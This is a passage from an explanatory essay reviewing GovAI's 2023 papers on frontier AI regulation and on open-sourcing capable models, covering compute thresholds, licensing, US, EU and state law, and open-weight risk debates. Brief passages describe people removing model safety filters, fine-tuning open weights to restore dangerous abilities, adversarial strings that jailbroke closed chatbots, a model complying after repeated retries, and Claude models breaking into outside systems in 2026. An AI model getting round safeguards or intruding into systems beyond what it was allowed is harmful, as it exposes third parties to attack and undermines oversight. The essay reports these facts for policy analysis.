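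Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere's research lab, one of the 24 authors, later turned against compute thresholds as governments had written them. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that governments had never justified their chosen numbers, and that small models were often overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters (the individual weights in a model). The example is weaker than it looks, because a model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute if its developer trains it for longer. But her general point was that better data and methods can replace compute, and the 2023 paper had described the same flaw in compute thresholds.

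Hooker also proposed a moving threshold, set each year at some percentile of the models released, together with an index of several risk measures. This threshold might move in the opposite direction from the one in the 2023 paper, because a percentile rises as developers use more compute each year, whereas a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability has to fall. The choice depends on whether the regulator wants to watch the leading models or every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Watching every such model is safer, but there may become too many to manage. Even with fixed thresholds, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25.

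A newer difficulty is that a model can become more capable by computing for longer when answering a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that a model below a training-compute threshold could match one above it this way. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing regime of this kind counted only training compute.

The best defence of thresholds is that they are useful as an easily applied first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024), both then at GovAI, argued that training compute was the most suitable measure available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Used only for this purpose, a threshold can withstand most of Hooker's objections, but it cannot show that the models below it are safe.

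### Power, capture and the authors' employers

Howard's larger objection was that strict safety rules would concentrate power. Because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, he argued, the rules would keep the full model inside a few companies and leave everyone else with a restricted service. Those companies would have an enormous advantage, and others would try to buy, steal or seize the model. He thought licensing would make this worse by letting a small, unelected board decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

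Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power. They wanted governments to be able to stop abuses of market dominance and to support wide access to low-risk systems. These measures address monopoly better than they address Howard's concern, the gap between people inside a lab and everyone outside it, which competition law does little to narrow. But Howard's remedy, wide access to the full models, would make the proliferation problem worse.

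"Frontier AI Regulation" conceded that any rule has costs for innovation and that acting too early could lock in bad rules. It tentatively suggested that its approach would still help smaller companies, which could build on models that someone else had already checked. It did not estimate the costs, so this remains a guess.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The companies have most of the expertise, so rules that draw on it may favour them. The paper suggested using independent experts, requiring waiting periods before officials could move between the regulator and the companies, and getting detailed advice from academics and civil society before putting the proposals into practice.

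The paper was open to the same suspicion. Seven of its authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and Howard drew attention to these ties. In its summary, GovAI called such suspicion "healthy" and asked readers to take little for granted. The proposed duties would have fallen mainly on those companies, which counts against the suspicion, but a costly rule can still benefit an established firm if it hurts newcomers more. The paper lists some disagreements among its authors but not who held which view, so readers cannot tell which proposals the lab employees supported.

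GovAI sought out critics. Anderljung and Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, gave Howard drafts of the paper before publication, and another author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his critique. Howard and Irene Solaiman, policy director at the AI company Hugging Face, also responded to the paper in a public webinar that summer (GovAI, *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*, 2023).

### The 2023 executive order and the question of influence

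In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order provided what the paper calls visibility, but did not require developers to obtain licences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise judged visibility "shovel-ready" but requirements for security and risk assessment less ready. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

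The order uses the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, 10^26. The passage in their paper does not mention the order and probably predates it, but the figure may not have been in the version released in July. Even if it was, officials looking for a round number above every existing model could have arrived at it independently.

Contact with politicians is easier to show. Anton Korinek, one of the paper's lead authors, moderated a public conversation with Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, on 14 September 2023, according to Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Another author, Gillian Hadfield, sat on the panel. But a public event is not evidence that anyone changed a policy. The paper was also not the first to propose licensing, as it quoted Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, calling for it. A reference to the paper in testimony to Congress or in drafting documents would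 be much better evidence of its influence than a shared number.

The definition has remained in use, at least among researchers. In November 2026, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* listed it almost word for word among several in use and concluded that frontier AI still had no agreed definition.

### Europe and the American states

The European Union went further than the 2023 order. Its AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, or face fines. This is close to the paper's middle option, a supervisory authority with penalties. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a developer could get around a compute threshold by using a large model to train a smaller one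 that stays below it. The Act allows for this by letting regulators consider benchmarks and other indicators as well.

California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A milder law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028.

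These state laws provide much of the visibility that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, and the Illinois law adds outside scrutiny. Common standards are still largely missing because developers write their own frameworks. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

### Licensing in practice

The federal government came closest to licensing in June 2026, when Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order expressly authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

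That same month, the government used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that the export rules were a strained legal basis for the ban. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by federal officials.

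The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement licensing in practice. It was still unclear which models the arrangement covered.

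This is very different from the 2023 paper's proposal that regulators have public standards and enough expertise before using their strongest powers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it came after release and without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Because the government was already on bad terms with the company, outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or hostility. NYU Stern's article was more hopeful about the order itself, which also provides for a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous. Just Security pointed out that a mandatory licensing system would still need authority from Congress to be lawful.

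Anderljung and colleagues warned that a government could abuse its power over frontier AI for "narrow political interests". They asked who should hold that power and what checks it would need, but did not propose an answer.

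## The report on open-sourcing highly capable models

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up control of it, so most rules about safe deployment stop working. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (September 2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues examined whether developers should keep doing this as models improved. They concluded that open-sourcing had mostly done good, but that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models likely to appear soon. They recommended that developers not open-source those models, at least initially. GovAI's survey respondents had already agreed, on average, with a rule against unsafe open-sourcing. None of the report's 22 authors listed an AI company as an affiliation.

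They called models "highly capable" if they did well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as people or better. They avoided the word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model can still be dangerous after better ones have overtaken it.

The thesis is more cautious than it first appears. In a footnote, the authors say that they do not consider existing models too risky to open-source and make no prediction about the next generation. They also advise assuming that the next generation could pose extreme risks, meaning serious physical harm or disruption of key functions of society. This advice is compatible with the footnote because it is a precaution rather than a prediction, but that also means a harmless generation of models would not refute the thesis.

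### What a developer gives away

A developer can publish the parts of a model separately. The architecture is the code that sets the model's structure, and the weights are the numbers it learns in training. Seger and colleagues called a model open-source if anyone could download its architecture and weights for free. Users also need code to run the model, but that is easy to write.

The report ignored licences when deciding which models counted as open-source. Meta's Llama 2 was not open-source by the traditional software definition, because its licence restricted very large companies and banned using the model's outputs to train other language models. But breaches are hard to trace, and a licence will not deter someone planning a serious crime. Most people now call such models open-weight, which is more accurate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable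 open releases it examined included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Publishing the weights is irreversible because people keep and share their copies. The developer can offer a safer version later but cannot make anyone use it.

Supporters of open models often point to open-source software such as Linux, where outsiders find flaws and share fixes. To test the comparison, the report used a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what attackers could have learned anyway, how well each side can use the information, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily they spread. For software, these factors favour publication, because attackers can often find a flaw themselves, and a patch usually removes it completely and reaches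 users through automatic updates.

Flaws in AI models are harder to fix than flaws in other software. Researchers often cannot find the cause of a model's bad behaviour, and their fixes are rarely complete. Users may also refuse a safety update because it removes a capability. "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" tentatively concludes that open-sourcing AI models favours attackers more than open-sourcing other software does.

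Software now compares less favorably than it did then. *Open-weight models*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, which shows that publishing a patch can help attackers before it protects anyone.

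### How the harm would arise

The report describes how open weights make deliberate misuse easier. A user can remove a safety filter, which in the image generator Stable Diffusion required deleting one line of code. A user can also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen data to restore or add dangerous abilities. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API (an interface that lets customers use a model without having a copy of it) can inspect the fine-tuning data, but nobody inspects what people do on their own machines.

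Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

The authors worried that such models could be misused for political influence campaigns, state surveillance, scams, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. To show how cheap misuse could be, they estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, but at most six cents to answer a 750-word prompt. An attacker looking for one weakness in a power grid might need only a few answers.

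Harm can also happen without malice. Companies that build products on a flawed model inherit its flaws, and they may undo the developer's fixes when they modify the model.

These mechanisms are convincing. The report says much less about how large the added harm would be, and its critics concentrated on this gap.

### Outside scrutiny without open weights

Seger and colleagues considered how far each main benefit of open-sourcing would apply to highly capable models and whether a safer method could achieve the same end. Their discussion of outside scrutiny is the clearest example of this approach.

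The argument for openness is that many independent testers will find problems a developer misses. Testers can often find simple bugs, such as a leak of user data, without the weights, although full access helps. Unexpected abilities are harder to find, because testers may have to fine-tune the model to reveal them.

The report offered several substitutes:

- **Staged release.** The developer offers progressively larger versions through an API and watches how people misuse them. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, it should not publish the weights, because users could remove those safeguards. This delays the benefits and may let competitors take customers.
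- **Privileged access.** Chosen auditors download the model or use a special research API. A download can leak, an API may restrict the tests, and a developer can pick friendly auditors.
- **Bounties.** The developer pays members of the public who report failures. An OpenAI trial drew over 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, but seemed to reveal little that OpenAI's own testers had missed.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggested mandatory audits, with findings reported to the public or a government body, to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. Outsiders would still need permission to investigate, as METR did at Anthropic. With open weights, they can study a model without permission, but they don't get access to the company's internal records, which METR also relied on.

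### Progress and the spread of control

The second benefit is faster progress. The report found that open-sourcing helps most with new applications, because outside developers can adapt a model and test it thoroughly inside their own products. It predicted less effect on the most advanced capabilities, since few outsiders have enough computing power, data and staff.

For safety research, an API is often enough to test a model's behaviour, but studying its internal workings requires nearly full access. The 2023 report argued that methods for such study were too immature for the largest models, so open-sourcing those models would add little. However, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) wrote in a July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that some of its own research now needs open weights.

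The report proposed plugins reviewed before release, research APIs, and model downloads for vetted partners as alternatives to open-sourcing. An independent body could choose the researchers to prevent favouritism. These alternatives would serve planned research reasonably well but would exclude uses that nobody thought to apply for.

The last benefit, the spread of control over AI, is the hardest to replace. The report distinguished control over how people develop AI, who can use it, who profits and who governs it. Open-sourcing helps most with development and least with governance. It can even strengthen the original company, which can absorb outsiders' improvements and hire the people who made them. The report therefore suggested citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards and government regulation.

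These measures would give the public a say in a company's decisions without making anyone independent of the company. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access to the model. They could have kept their copies of an open model, and AISI counts this reliability among the benefits of open weights.

The report also expected open models to put only limited competitive pressure on large labs, which now looks too pessimistic. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a broad index, at 60% of the price. Yet the strongest open models come from companies, which have their own reasons to publish them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed the computing capacity of its Chinese developer, Moonshot. Releasing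 the weights would let the model spread by running on other companies' machines.

### The recommendations

Seger and colleagues wanted developers and governments to accept that some models would be too risky to open at first, though developers might open them later, once society had better defences. Before any open release, a developer should assess how people could remove safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm, and have its red teams attempt both. Sometimes it is better to keep an ability out of the model. After users disabled Stable Diffusion's filter, the model's maker removed inappropriate images from the training data of later versions. Developers should also clarify why they want to open a model and consider whether a safer method would achieve the same goals.

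Standard-setters should work with open-source communities to decide which combinations of components are safe to publish. Where the stakes are high enough, governments should enforce safety measures through liability, mandatory assessments, fines or licences. Liability is more flexible, but courts can apply it only after harm has occurred, and a developer's responsibility is hard to establish when a criminal used the model to cause the harm. Regulation can work before release, but it costs more and industry may capture the regulator.

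*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that there were still no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### The marginal-risk argument

Three months after the GovAI report, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others took a different approach in Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that the important question was how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as search engines. They called this added danger marginal risk, and found little evidence of it for most of the feared harms.

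They made an exception for sexual images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented, where the harm from open models was better documented. But the image generators responsible needed far less computing power than large language models, so licensing only the models that used the most computing power would not cover them. They also warned that licensing and liability would hurt open developers most, since a developer cannot control what others do with its weights.

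Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of the added, or marginal, risk, assesses how hard it is to defend against, and states the uncertainties. The GovAI report follows parts of this method. It addresses marginal risk by considering what attackers could have learned anyway, but it never estimates the size of the difference.

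The US government largely adopted the marginal approach. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, drew on 332 public comments. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from models already open. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but could not rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and be ready to act.

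NTIA also recognised that the main weakness of waiting for evidence is that proof of a danger may arrive only after someone has released the dangerous model. Comparing new models with existing ones has another flaw, because if each release is only slightly riskier than the last, each can pass the test while the total danger grows. *AI openness*, a post on the OECD's website, calls this the "boiling frog" effect.

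The two sides disagree about the evidence on how much open models help attackers and whether they help defenders more. Better experiments could narrow this disagreement, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

Experiments cannot settle how much certainty a government needs before it restricts something useful, or whether power held by a few companies is worse than a small chance of catastrophe. As CSET noted, people with different priorities and time horizons can reach different conclusions about the same models. GovAI wrote mainly about future models and the Stanford group about existing evidence, so they contradicted each other less than the public argument suggested.

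### Building and opening

Critics could also object that the danger comes mainly from building such models, rather than from opening them. The GovAI report partly concedes this, since people misuse closed models too. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so while Anthropic still controlled them. Keeping the weights private is not enough to prevent harms of that kind. It helps more against misuse by criminals, because the developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model.

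Recent measurements strengthen the objection. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how long open models took to match the scores of closed ones. Epoch AI and AISI made similar comparisons, including some for cybersecurity alone.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
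| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, mainly GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Once a closed lab builds a new ability, the public can expect something similar within months. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare, and found that in cybersecurity it had shrunk since 2025, when it was 6–10 months. One developer's decision to keep its weights private achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model. For the GovAI report's advice to work well, developers across companies and countries would have to follow it, and several of the leading open models are Chinese.

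### The forecast against the evidence

In cybersecurity, events have moved toward the risks the report described. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied after a few more attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. These tests measure what models will do, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. The results show that the means of attack are available, but not how often criminals use them successfully.

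The evidence on biology is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This counts against the fear that a chatbot can already turn a beginner into a competent biologist. The trial does not rule out a modest effect, and it did not test trained scientists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

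The best-documented harm from open models remains sexual imagery, which is serious but does not meet the report's definition of extreme risk. NTIA also cited a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. There is no known case of an open model causing a catastrophe. The report's expectation that dangerous abilities would spread was right, at least in hacking, but nobody has yet shown that the risks of open-sourcing any particular model outweighed the benefits.

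### The OECD report and the European negotiations

GovAI said in its annual report that the work formed the basis of a forthcoming OECD report and was "referenced in the EU AI Act trilogue", the negotiations between the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission.

The OECD claim is largely correct. Elizabeth Seger, the GovAI report's lead author, drafted an earlier version of the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), according to its acknowledgements. The paper also reuses some of the GovAI report's explanation of why the term "open source" fits AI badly, including the same examples.

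But the argument had changed by the time the paper appeared in August 2025, after officials discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024. Its summary does not repeat the thesis that some models should stay closed. It calls misuse in biology and chemistry a "speculative" risk, recommends weighing marginal risks and benefits within a broader assessment, and asks developers to consider the downsides of not releasing weights. The paper started from GovAI's work, but its conclusions are closer to Stanford's. A later OECD paper covers only the benefits of openness and leaves the risks to future research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

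The European claim is harder to check because the negotiations were private and no known public record shows who cited the report or why. Stanford HAI noted in December 2023 that the AI Act appeared to exempt open models below its compute threshold. Stricter treatment of the largest open models fits GovAI's argument, but negotiators could easily have reached that compromise without the report. The report does have a public citation, though only in a footnote, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.
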